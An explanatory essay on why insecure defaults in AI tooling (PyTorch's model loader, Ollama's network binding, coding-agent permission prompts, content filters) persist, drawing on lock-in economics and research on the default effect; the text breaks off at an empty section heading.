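# Why unsafe defaults persist in AI tools, and how they are changed

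## What defaults in AI tools decide, and for whom

A default is the setting a program uses when its user doesn't specify one. Software for building and running AI systems has many defaults. PyTorch, an open-source Python library for building and training neural networks, has a default for how it reads a saved model. Model servers, which keep a trained model in memory and answer requests to it, have defaults for which machines may connect. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, have defaults for when to stop and ask. Many of these defaults affect only speed or tidiness, but others affect safety, and some of those stayed in place while the software's own documentation contained warnings about them.

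Here is a line of Python that loads a model from a file:

```
model = torch.load("model.pt")
```

The programmer has named only a file, so PyTorch fills in the function's `weights_only` argument. The reference page for PyTorch's *torch.load* gives the current default as True, which means the loader accepts only tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a trained model), simple types such as numbers and text, dictionaries, and any other types the user has approved. Before version 2.6 the default was False, and the same line passed the file to pickle, Python's general-purpose loader, which can run code hidden in the file. Which of the two happens depends on the installed version of PyTorch, which the line doesn't show.

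### How a saved model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. An object in a running program is a structure in memory whose parts point to other parts. Pickling turns that structure into a string of bytes that can be stored in a file, and unpickling rebuilds it. Simpler formats such as JSON do this for plain data like text, numbers and lists. Pickle can also save instances of classes the programmer defined, usually with no extra code. This is useful in research, where an unfinished training run may consist of a model, some settings and a few custom objects, all of which one command can save.

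A pickle file stores the name of a class and the module where Python can find it, but not the class's code. The file works like a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and one possible instruction is to import a function by name and call it with given arguments. Ordinary files use this instruction to reconstruct objects, but it is unsafe because the standard loader will import and call whatever function the file names.

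The documentation for Python's *pickle* includes a harmless demonstration, a hand-written pickle 35 bytes long. It names `os.system`, a function that passes a command to the operating system, then supplies the text `echo hello world` and an instruction to call the function on that text. Loading the pickle runs the command, which prints "hello world" on the screen. An attacker would use a different command, and it would run with all the permissions of the person who loaded the file. Because the command runs during loading, inspecting the model afterwards would not prevent the attack.

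PyTorch's restricted loader closes this route. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the loader cannot import anything while it reads a file, and it calls only a fixed list of functions needed for ordinary tensors and a few simple types. Loading a file that needs anything else produces an error. This safer default reduces the danger but does not eliminate it, and the PyTorch developers still tell users never to load data from an untrusted source, even with the restriction on.

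### What the words mean when a default changes

A default is safety-relevant if it changes the chance or size of harm, whether through security, a model's behaviour or people's oversight of the model. It is insecure if it leaves a known protection off or a known danger in place. The old default of `torch.load` did both. PyTorch already had a restricted loader, and its documentation at the time described pickle as insecure, but users got the protection only if they set `weights_only=True`.

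A protection is opt-in if users must turn it on, and opt-out if it stays on until they turn it off. Both offer the same choices, so a user who knows and cares about the setting can get the same result under either. The results differ for everyone else, including people who don't know they have a choice.

Backward compatibility means that code and files made for an old version of software still work with a new one. Python guarantees it for the pickle format across releases, with some conditions for the move from Python 2 to Python 3. A breaking change makes previously working code, files or configurations fail or behave differently. The developer mikaylagawarecki announced PyTorch's new loading default in a notice titled *BC-Breaking Change*, which listed what to expect. Files that hold only tables of weights should load as before. Files that hold a whole model object, which PyTorch had already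 advised against, would now fail unless the user passed `weights_only=False`. That argument is an override, a setting that restores the old behaviour. PyTorch also offers an override for a whole program, an environment variable that turns the restriction off wherever the code leaves the argument out.

When a default changes, code that behaves differently can be worse than code that fails, because a failure is visible. Division in PyTorch is a small example. Up to version 1.5, dividing a tensor holding the integer 5 by one holding 3 gave 1, because the library rounded down. In version 1.7 the same expression gave 1.6667. A calculation that relied on the rounding comes out wrong, and no error appears. PyTorch kept the old division for models saved in one particular format before version 1.6, even when a newer version loads them. This is a form of grandfathering, in which a new default applies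 to new work while existing work keeps the old one.

A tool's installed base is all the users, code and files that rely on its current behaviour. A programmer can edit a line of code in a minute, but there may be nobody left to convert a model file from a finished project.

### Addresses, logins, prompts and filters

A server program waits for requests at a network address, which determines who can reach it. A program listening on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, accepts connections only from the same computer, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them over any of the machine's network interfaces, including any that face the internet. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, listens on 127.0.0.1 by default.

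Authentication is the check on who is asking, such as by a password or secret key. The hosting company centron's *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026) points out that one environment variable moves Ollama from the loopback address to the network, and that its interface has no login in either place. A missing login does little harm on a laptop that accepts connections only from itself, but on an open network it lets in anyone who finds the server. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) explains that such a visitor can use up expensive computing time and copy or tamper with the models. On workflow tools that can execute code, the visitor can also run arbitrary programs on the host.

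An Ollama server that strangers can reach is only partly the result of an insecure default. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, treats such exposure as the predictable outcome of how developers ship this kind of software, and notes that Ollama's documented setup for several users sets the address to 0.0.0.0. That is a fair point about the documentation, but someone still has to choose that address, whereas the server has no login by default.

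Permission prompts are requests that a person approve an AI agent's action before it runs. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems and found some form of approval during operation in 15. They also sorted systems by what an agent may do before the user configures anything. Aider, a coding agent that ships without a sandbox (an environment that limits which files and networks a program can use), counts as open. OpenAI's Codex, which confines the agent to a workspace with the network off, counts as closed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, falls in between.

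Their paper attributes every public incident in its collection to open defaults. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the open group also includes Copilot CLI's "YOLO mode", in which the agent skips all approvals. Users switch that mode on themselves, so it provides little evidence about the settings a product ships with. The paper lists Copilot CLI's ordinary directory permissions as closed.

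Prompts interrupt users more often than the file-loading restriction does. A user who loads plain weights will probably never notice `weights_only`, but one who asks a coding agent to reorganise a login module may face dozens of prompts in a single task, according to Wang and colleagues. Each prompt takes a little attention, so users have a reason to switch prompts off that has nothing to do with old code.

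Content filters check a model's inputs or outputs for material such as sexual content or instructions for violence. The company that offers a model over the internet may apply a filter to every request or let its customers decide. On Amazon's Bedrock, a service for using hosted models, the filters are called guardrails and are opt-in, so customers must attach them explicitly. People who use an app built on Bedrock do not make that choice and may not know that anyone did.

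| Setting | Who chooses the default | Who bears the harm | What breaks if the default becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a model file loads | Maintainers of the library | Whoever loads the file, and others who use the same machine | Files that hold whole model objects or unusual types |
| Listening address | Developers of the server | The operator, and people whose data pass through the server | Connections from other machines |
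| Authentication | Developers of the server | The operator, who loses computing time, models or the host itself | Scripts and apps that send no key |
| Permission prompts | The agent's vendor | The user, and owners of any system the agent can reach | Unattended runs, which stall while they wait for an answer |
| Content filter | The model's provider | People who use the finished app, and third parties | Legitimate requests that the filter wrongly blocks |

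In every row, the person who chooses the default is different from the person harmed if it turns out badly. They can be further removed from each other when software is built on other software. For example, a developer who uses `torch.load` in an app passes PyTorch's default on to users who have never heard of PyTorch.

One response is to make manufacturers responsible for safe defaults. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, describes products as secure by default when they resist the most common attacks without extra steps or extra charge. The usual alternative is a "hardening guide", which explains how to make a product safe after installation, but CISA and its partners observe that many organisations don't know these guides exist. They suggest shipping products locked down instead, with a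 "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each setting.

### Where a default comes from

Some insecure defaults are deliberate trade-offs. *InferD* notes that the documentation for Ray, a system for spreading AI work over many machines, describes the control dashboard as unauthenticated by design, on the assumption that a firewall protects the whole cluster. That assumption is disputable, but the documentation shows that it was deliberate.

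Other defaults began as conveniences for a tool's early users. Pickle in PyTorch looks like one of these. PyTorch's documentation recommends saving with pickle for prototyping, research and training. Pickle files can run code when loaded, which is a small risk among colleagues sharing files but a larger one when people download models from strangers. The current recommendation doesn't show why PyTorch's first developers chose pickle, though. A design note or commit message from the time would be better evidence of their reasons.

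Other defaults are accidents, settings that nobody considered at all, though this is easier to suspect than to prove. Up to version 1.5, a PyTorch function for filling a tensor with one value returned decimal-point numbers even when the programmer asked for a whole number. That could have been an oversight, or it could equally have reflected a view that neural networks mostly run on decimal-point numbers anyway. The documentation describes the behaviour and its replacement but doesn't explain the reasoning. Calling a default accidental requires evidence about its origin, such as a developer's admission that they hadn't thought about it or a record of the decision that never mentions the alternative.

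A default's age alone isn't evidence of neglect. Python added version 5 of its pickle format in release 3.8 but made it the default only in 3.14, six releases later. Older releases of Python can't read the newer format, so an early switch would have produced files that many people couldn't open. The delay is at least as consistent with a deliberate wait as with neglect.

A default may also survive for a different reason than the one it was chosen for. Suppose a developer picks a setting for convenience, and years later the maintainers consider changing it but keep it to avoid disrupting existing users. That decision makes the default a trade-off, even if it wasn't one originally.

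### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic theory can describe the conditions under which an early choice outlasts better alternatives, but it cannot show that a particular library's setting met them. Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect because researchers can give similar people different defaults and compare what they do. However, volunteers in a short study have no existing code that a changed default could break.

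Internet scans can measure how common a configuration is, but not why it is in use. *InferD* cites a scan of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services that found authentication widely absent. From outside, a server whose operator followed the manual can look the same as one opened on purpose or a decoy run by a researcher.

Surveys and studies of developers' reports can reveal reasons, but they depend on what people notice and how researchers classify it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) groups the security problems that developers of AI projects report into 32 kinds and describes insecure default configurations and user misconfigurations as the most common. This supports taking defaults seriously, but it doesn't show what share of the problems comes from defaults, because the category combines settings that shipped unsafe with settings that users changed without understanding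 them.

Case histories can follow a single default from the first warning to the change, with dates and stated reasons. But they tend to leave out defaults that never changed, because a project publishes a notice when it changes a default and usually publishes nothing otherwise.

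## Economic theory of why early choices persist

Since the 1980s, economists have argued about whether an early choice can keep out a better one. They are debating path dependence, in which a present outcome depends on the order of past events, including small or accidental ones. Its most worrying form is lock-in, where switching costs keep an option in use even when another would be better. Economists developed the theory with typewriters, railways and video recorders in mind. It needs some adjusting for software defaults, mainly because a default has an owner who can change it.

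### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies that do the same job and improve as more people adopt them. Users arrive one at a time in random order. Each adopts whichever technology benefits them more at the time, and keeps it. Half the users lean towards technology A and half towards B.

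Suppose a user's favourite starts out worth 2 units more than the other option, and each adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Writing nA and nB for the number of people already using each, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| User who leans towards A | 2 + 0.1 × nA | 0.1 × nB |
| User who leans towards B | 0.1 × nA | 2 + 0.1 × nB |

A user who leans towards B will still adopt A if A's popularity outweighs the user's own taste:

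```
0.1 × nA  >  2 + 0.1 × nB
nA − nB   >  2 / 0.1
nA − nB   >  20
```

The critical lead is the preference gap divided by the gain per adopter, which here is 20. When A leads by 20, users who lean towards B are indifferent between the two. When A leads by 21, even they choose A, so every later user chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

Before that point everyone takes their favourite, and each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a running count of heads minus tails. Such a count eventually passes any fixed limit, so one technology is certain to take the market, but nobody can tell in advance which. With these numbers, the lead takes an average of 441 arrivals (21 squared) to reach that point, if indifferent users stick with their favourites.

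The better technology does not always win. Suppose the users who lean towards A care twice as much, with a gap of 4, so that they keep choosing A until B leads by more than 40. Users would be better off on average if everyone settled on A, but B still wins about a third of the time (21 chances in 62), because users may happen to arrive in an order that gives B a lead of 41 before A has a lead of 21.

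A small subsidy won't reverse the result. Once A leads by 100, its popularity is worth 10 units to a user who would otherwise prefer B by 2, so a subsidy for B would have to exceed 8 units to win that user over. The required amount rises with every new adopter of A. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which uses an earlier version of the model, points out that a large subsidy risks driving the dominant technology out altogether.

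This theory assumes that a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. Hydroelectric power becomes less attractive as its use grows, because the best dam sites are taken first and later ones cost more. In such cases, users move towards whichever of two competing options is behind, and the two share the market. They can also share it if additional users eventually stop adding value. This seems likely for software, since the ten-thousandth user of a library probably adds less value than the hundredth.

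People choose PyTorch for many reasons and get its loading behaviour along with the rest, so the model is better at explaining why a library stays popular than why one of its settings persists. Defaults more closely match a pattern that Arthur considered the most common in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to the technology, and alternatives can't get started. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. PyTorch's early reliance on pickle may be another.

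### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its layout to a typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes developed between 1867 and 1873. The metal bars that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington manufactured the machine, but at the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Some rival machines had no such bars, and one rival keyboard's main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. The industry was nevertheless settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

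David's explanation centres on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. Typists' training had to match their employers' machines, so QWERTY training became more useful as offices bought QWERTY machines, and the machines became more attractive to buy as more typists learned the layout. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because changing a machine's layout cost less than retraining a typist.

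Saved models have similar features. A file must work with the software that loads it, a shared format is more useful when more people can read it, and old files can be hard to convert. But users who load ordinary weights did not have to change anything when PyTorch changed its default, unlike typists, who had to relearn all the keys when they changed keyboards.

David also argued that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented. According to the Navy, the speed typists gained by switching repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days.

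The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis tracked down the Navy's report and describe its faults in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and gave 18 others further training on QWERTY. Speeds rose by 75% in the Dvorak group and 28% in the QWERTY group. However, the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which shrank the measured improvement. Dvorak, who stood to gain from the patent, was the Navy's top expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one.

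A US government test in the 1950s had the opposite result. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who kept practising on QWERTY. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Twenty typists are too few to establish which keyboard is best, but David's argument needed Dvorak to have a large advantage, and the more careful test didn't find one.

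QWERTY may not have been much of an accident either. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports a count of the letter pairs in a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain that would have used neighbouring type bars on the early machine and so risked a jam. QWERTY produced 146 of these pairs and Dvorak's layout 2,358. This advantage became less important as typewriter designs changed around 1900, but the keyboard stayed. Galbraith and Kay reject path dependence as the explanation and argue that no alternative is enough of an improvement to justify switching. QWERTY still dominates even though computer users can rearrange their keys in software.

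So a choice, including a default setting, can outlast its original reason without becoming a bad one. A setting may be harmless even if nobody today would choose it for the reason its developers first had.

Some experimental evidence supports the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no laboratory market that stayed with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger lies mostly "in the minds of theorists". This finding is hard to apply to old software, because people in a laboratory market have no archive of files that a switch would make unreadable.

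### Telling a mistake from an old choice

Part of the disagreement comes from using one term for several situations. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Their example is a person who parts their hair on the left on a whim and does so for life.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when making it.
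- **Third degree:** the outcome is inferior, and people could have avoided it, or could still correct it, at a cost smaller than the benefit.

The cost in the third-degree test includes the work of switching, plus any cost of negotiating an agreement among users or administering the change. A better option doesn't qualify if it would be too expensive to bring about.

Keeping an old default is a mistake when its maintainers know of a better setting and the benefits of switching outweigh all the drawbacks. It isn't a mistake if the default is harmless, or if replacing it would be worse than the harm it does. This can change over time even if the setting doesn't. Before PyTorch had a restricted loader, its maintainers couldn't make one the default. Once they had it, they could switch in any new release, and the remaining question was whether the protection justified the breakage.

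Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that third-degree cases are common, because people who know of a better option can often profit by bringing it about. Arthur's model excludes this possibility because nobody in it owns either technology, so nobody can pay early users to adopt the better one and recover the money later.

In the market for video recorders, companies owned the competing formats. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the US for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA began selling recorders in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Sony's early lead didn't protect it against a product that buyers preferred and that other companies had a financial reason to promote.

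Software maintainers have even more control in one respect, because they can change a default in the next release without winning over users one at a time. But the maintainers of a free library can't charge for preventing harm. They do the work and deal with the complaints, while other people get the benefits. The profit motive that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is therefore weak here, so a third-degree mistake can more easily last.

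### How a default gathers dependents

Engineers at Google have a rule about changing software, which they call Hyrum's law after a colleague. If a system has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody relying on it, whatever its developers have promised.

One example is the order of items in a set, a collection in which order is supposed to be meaningless. When a program goes through a set containing "apple", "banana" and "carrot", the words have to come out in some order, and some programmers write code that works only if that order stays the same. Later the developers may have a good reason to change it, such as defending against hash flooding, an attack that uses specially chosen data to make the underlying table very slow. Randomising the table helps to defend against the attack, but it also changes the order and breaks the code that relied on it. Some programs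 then use the shuffled order as a crude source of random numbers, and they would break if the order became fixed again.

Warning users in advance may not help. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93* describes GoodFastHash, a function that turns data into short numerical labels. Its developers warned in a comment that they might change the method. People still wrote tests that relied on the results staying in the same order, and built working systems that used the labels to find stored data. These uses then held back improvements to the function.

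A default is even easier to rely on, because its developers intend people to use it. Every call that omits a setting gets the default, though only some of those calls need it. The line `torch.load("model.pt")` looks the same in a program that needs pickle's full abilities and in one that would work with the restricted loader. Maintainers can't reliably count the programs that depend on the default by reading such lines, and they may discover some of them only by changing it.

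### What a change costs and what it saves

The third-degree test requires comparing the cost of a change with the harm it would prevent. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 5,000 of a library's 100,000 users depend on an insecure default. When the maintainers change it, half of them adapt their code at a cost of $200 each, for a one-off total of $500,000. The other half use an override, which costs them nothing but leaves them unprotected. The other 97,500 users are protected, assuming none of them turn the protection off.

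If the change prevents $5 of expected harm per protected user a year, it saves $487,500 annually and pays for itself in about a year. Keeping the old default would then be a third-degree mistake for any library likely to last much longer than a year. At $0.50 per user, the change saves only $48,750 annually and takes about ten years to pay for itself, or nearly fifteen if future savings are discounted at 5% a year. Few maintainers could be confident that their library will still be in use by then.

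| | Starting case | Less harm prevented | Twice the users | Twice the users, more dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share who depend on the old behaviour | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| One-off cost | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Protected users | 97,500 | 97,500 | 195,000 | 190,000 |
| Harm prevented per protected user a year | $5 | $0.50 | $5 | $5 |
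| Saving a year | $487,500 | $48,750 | $975,000 | $950,000 |
| Years to pay back | 1.0 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Without the override, all 5,000 dependents would have to adapt, at a cost of $1 million, and the change would take two years to pay back even at $5 per user. The override halves that cost and gives up only $12,500 a year in protection. The $12,500 estimate assumes that people who use the override are no more exposed to attack than anyone else, which may not be true of people who load unusual files.

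If the installed base doubles before the change, the cost and the annual saving both double, so the payback period stays the same. A large installed base alone therefore does not make a change a bad idea. Waiting is still expensive. If the maintainers had changed the default earlier, the extra 2,500 people could have written their code for the new one instead of having to spend $200 each now. Meanwhile, the original users have gone without protection worth $487,500 a year.

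The payback period gets longer if dependence also becomes more common, as in the last column. Adapting may also take more work for each user. Google's engineers observe that a project's first big upgrade is especially painful, because the code has accumulated hidden assumptions, the team has little practice, and several years of changes arrive at once.

The expected harm is the hardest number to find. An expected harm of $5 per user could reflect a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 in a given year, and 50 cents could reflect a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss. Among 97,500 users, the first rate would produce about ten incidents a year and the second about one. Maintainers might struggle to tell these rates apart, since a victim may not trace an attack to a library's default or report it to anyone who works on the library.

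The people who pay for the change are much easier to find than the people it protects. In the starting case, 2,500 users each have a $200 problem that began when they installed the new version. About ten people avoided an attack that year because of the change, but they don't know it. Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, describes complaints as a built-in mechanism for keeping software compatible, and warns that users can force maintainers to preserve behaviour the maintainers don't want. How far maintainers give in depends partly on what they value, but the messages they receive are a poor guide to whether the change was worthwhile. They could get little except complaints even if the change recovers almost its whole cost in the first year.

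## Experiments on how defaults steer people and programmers

Changing a default protects people only if they leave the new setting alone. Economists and psychologists have tested how often people keep a default with pensions, organ donation and purchases, mostly by comparing people who have to opt in with people who have to opt out. The difference between the two groups, called the default effect, is often large but varies widely. Most of the evidence comes from people answering a question about their own lives. A programmer who calls a library, by contrast, has a task to finish, and the safer setting sometimes gets in the way.

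### Pensions and organ donors

In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large American company that had changed how employees joined its 401(k), a pension plan into which employees pay part of their salary. New employees originally had to sign up. From April 1998 the company enrolled them automatically and put 3% of their salary into a low-risk fund, unless they left the plan or changed these settings.

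About 49% of employees hired in the year before the change had joined the plan, compared with 86% of those hired after it. Most of those the company enrolled also kept the default 3% contribution and fund, a combination almost nobody had picked when employees had to choose for themselves. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice.

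Hiring dates determined which default people got, so this was a natural experiment rather than a randomised one. The two groups could have differed in some other way, but only a big difference that appeared at the same date could explain the result. A new release of a library similarly divides programmers by when they install it.

People can keep a default and still get little of the benefit its designers intended. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues analysed nine 401(k) pension plans and found that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run. Employees often change jobs, and they withdraw a large share of their savings when they leave.

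The same gap appears in the best-known research on defaults, which concerns organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group learned that residents were not donors unless they chose to be, and another that residents were donors unless they chose not to be. A third group had to choose with no default. The share who agreed to donate was 42% under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default.

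Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the 40-point difference. The third group's result also suggests that the opt-in default suppressed a choice most people were willing to make. If most programmers would likewise choose a restricted file loader when asked, a library could protect them nearly as well by requiring a choice as by making the restricted loader the default. But a required argument would break every existing call that omits it, including calls that load harmless files.

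Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four opt-in countries, between 4% of people (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) had registered as donors. In the seven opt-out countries, between 86% (Sweden) and nearly 100% (Austria) counted as consenting. The Netherlands, a country of 15.8 million people, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, and the consent rate didn't change. This is discouraging for any project that relies on written warnings to make up for its defaults.

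These national figures count everyone in an opt-out country who hasn't objected, including people who have never heard of the policy. The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for medical infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 14.1 donors per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out, an increase of 16%. Families can still refuse under opt-out, and doctors may hesitate to rely on consent that nobody actively gave.

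Later work is more cautious still. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, describes presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends investing in the hospitals and staff that transplants depend on. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites a policy study in which donation defaults did not increase donation. Counting the programs that use a safer loader could mislead in the same way, since it would measure use of a setting and not how many attacks failed.

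### The average effect and its spread

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, with 73,675 participants in total. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.68, meaning that the difference between the two groups was 0.68 times the ordinary spread within them. This scale lets researchers average results in dollars with results in percentages.

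For yes-or-no choices they calculated d with an arcsine transformation. Its usual form, with p1 for the share choosing an option under opt-out and p2 for the share under opt-in, is:

```
d = 2 × arcsin(√p1) − 2 × arcsin(√p2)
```

The 82% and 42% in the organ-donation experiment give an effect size (d) of about 0.86. An effect of the average size, 0.68, would raise the use of a protection to 81% of people if 50% used it before, but to only 29% if 5% did. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, opt-out defaults increased the share of people choosing the option by 27 percentage points on average.

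The effects varied widely around that average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose the option when it was the default. Only about 2% of the variation came from chance differences between samples. The rest reflects real differences between the studies, so a maintainer who knew only the average would have little idea what changing a particular default would do.

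Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and probably smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people may have weaker preferences about products than about the environment. The effects did not differ detectably between studies in a laboratory and studies in ordinary life. Programmers often have a strong preference, at least for code that runs, so their choices would be closer to the environmental ones than to the consumer ones.

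Two other meta-analyses give similar averages for defaults. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, put the effect at 0.62. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports 0.58 from 14 observations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. All three analyses draw on published research and would share any bias in what gets published, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

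### The dispute over publication bias

Most of the argument about bias concerns nudges in general. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without removing options or significantly changing the financial incentives. Defaults are one kind of nudge. Others include reminders, simpler forms, and letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'.

Mertens and colleagues originally reported an average effect of 0.45 for nudges of all kinds. The research-methods blog Data Colada quotes the corrected abstract, which reports an average of 0.43 across 447 effects. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, a sign that researchers or journals had left disappointing results unpublished. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged this and estimated how much different amounts of bias would reduce the average, but they left their headline figure unadjusted.

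Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They combined several models of how publication bias might arise, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

Maier and colleagues did not analyse defaults separately. Their nearest category, "structure", also includes changes to the range of options and to the consequences attached to them. The category's average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.43, and the data were about equally compatible with some average effect and with none. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. The paper's title therefore describes this category poorly. It is much more accurate for nudges that provide information,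 where the evidence was about 34 to one against an average effect.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They explicitly exempted defaults, which they still expected to have large and consistent effects. As evidence, they cited the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which used only one of the three corrections, trim-and-fill. This method estimates which results are missing from gaps in the pattern of published ones. For defaults, it suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, and filling the gaps raised the average to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advised caution about their bias checks, which can be unreliable when results vary this much. Until someone applies the newer corrections to defaults alone,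 0.68 should be treated as probably an overestimate, by an uncertain amount.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) defends the nudge literature by arguing that an average near zero can hide many real effects if some are positive and others negative. In the two reanalyses, the average effect among nudges that work in the intended direction is 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This is a good argument against the idea that nudges never work, but the two averages don't show that a new nudge will probably work. An average of only positive effects is always positive. If effects were spread symmetrically around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, that average would be about 0.4, even though half of all nudges would backfire.

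Replication Index is more persuasive about the problem with averaging such different studies. The largest effect in the data, a d of 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers who finished their main course all got the same maximum score for how much they had eaten, which reduced the spread of scores and inflated d. The d for customers' total calorie intake is about 0.80.

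Some of the best evidence on publication bias comes from government trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) uses the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for public agencies and keep the results of every trial. In 126 trials covering more than 23 million people, nudges increased the behaviour they targeted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 trials from academic journals. The journal trials were far smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge compared with 10,006 in the government trials. In the version published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference in average effect to selective publication.

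None of this measures the effect of defaults. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main comparison to keep the nudges in it similar. This removed only one trial, and they say institutional constraints largely prevent the nudge units from changing defaults. Their results are still a reason to distrust small published experiments, which include most experiments on programmers.

| Analysis | Material | Average effect | Bearing on defaults |
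|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | 58 opt-in and opt-out comparisons | d = 0.68 | Defaults only |
| Mertens and colleagues | Nudges of many kinds | d = 0.43 after a correction | Separate estimate of 0.62 for defaults, unadjusted for bias |
| Maier and colleagues | The same nudges, adjusted for bias | d = 0.04 | Undecided for the category that includes defaults |
| Szaszi and colleagues | The same nudges, adjusted in three other ways | d = −0.01 to 0.08 | Defaults named as an exception |
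| DellaVigna and Linos | 126 government trials and 26 academic ones | 1.4 and 8.7 percentage points | Default changes excluded |

### Why people keep a default

Researchers usually explain the default effect in three ways: effort, an implied recommendation, and use of the default as a reference point. These explanations lead to different expectations about a programmer who writes `torch.load("model.pt")`.

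Defaults persist partly because finding and choosing an alternative takes effort. Typing `weights_only=False` takes almost none, so most of the effort is in discovering that the argument exists. If effort matters most, an insecure default will last longest among programmers who have never had a reason to read the documentation, and programmers will quickly override a secure default once an error message names the argument that turns it off. Maintainers could discourage this by making the override more laborious, as Chile did with organ donation when it replaced a tick box for opting out with a notarised statement.

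People can also take a default as advice from whoever set it. Someone learning PyTorch might reasonably assume that its developers wouldn't choose a dangerous way to load a file, and conclude from the old default that ordinary loading was safe. If defaults work this way, they should have more influence in libraries whose maintainers programmers trust. The name of an override should matter too. `allow_code_execution=True` would take about as much typing as `weights_only=False`, but it would seem much less like something the maintainers recommend.

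According to the reference-point explanation, people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. A programmer who has always loaded whole model objects will see a restricted loader as the loss of a useful ability, while a newcomer will see overriding the restriction as giving up a protection. The same release should therefore annoy existing users and go unnoticed by new ones, which is an argument for grandfathering existing users.

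Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare the three explanations by having two trained raters judge how strongly each study's design involved each one. Defaults had larger effects when they looked more like recommendations or more like the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference. But the raters inferred what participants thought from descriptions of the studies, and the studies hardly varied in how difficult it was to opt out. Effort could still matter a great deal in software, where an override may take one word or require rewriting a program.

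*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours, and doesn't seem to depend on whether they were told about the nudge. Most programmers presumably want a file to load and don't want it to run an attacker's code. The default effect may disappear when they can't have both.

### Experiments with programmers

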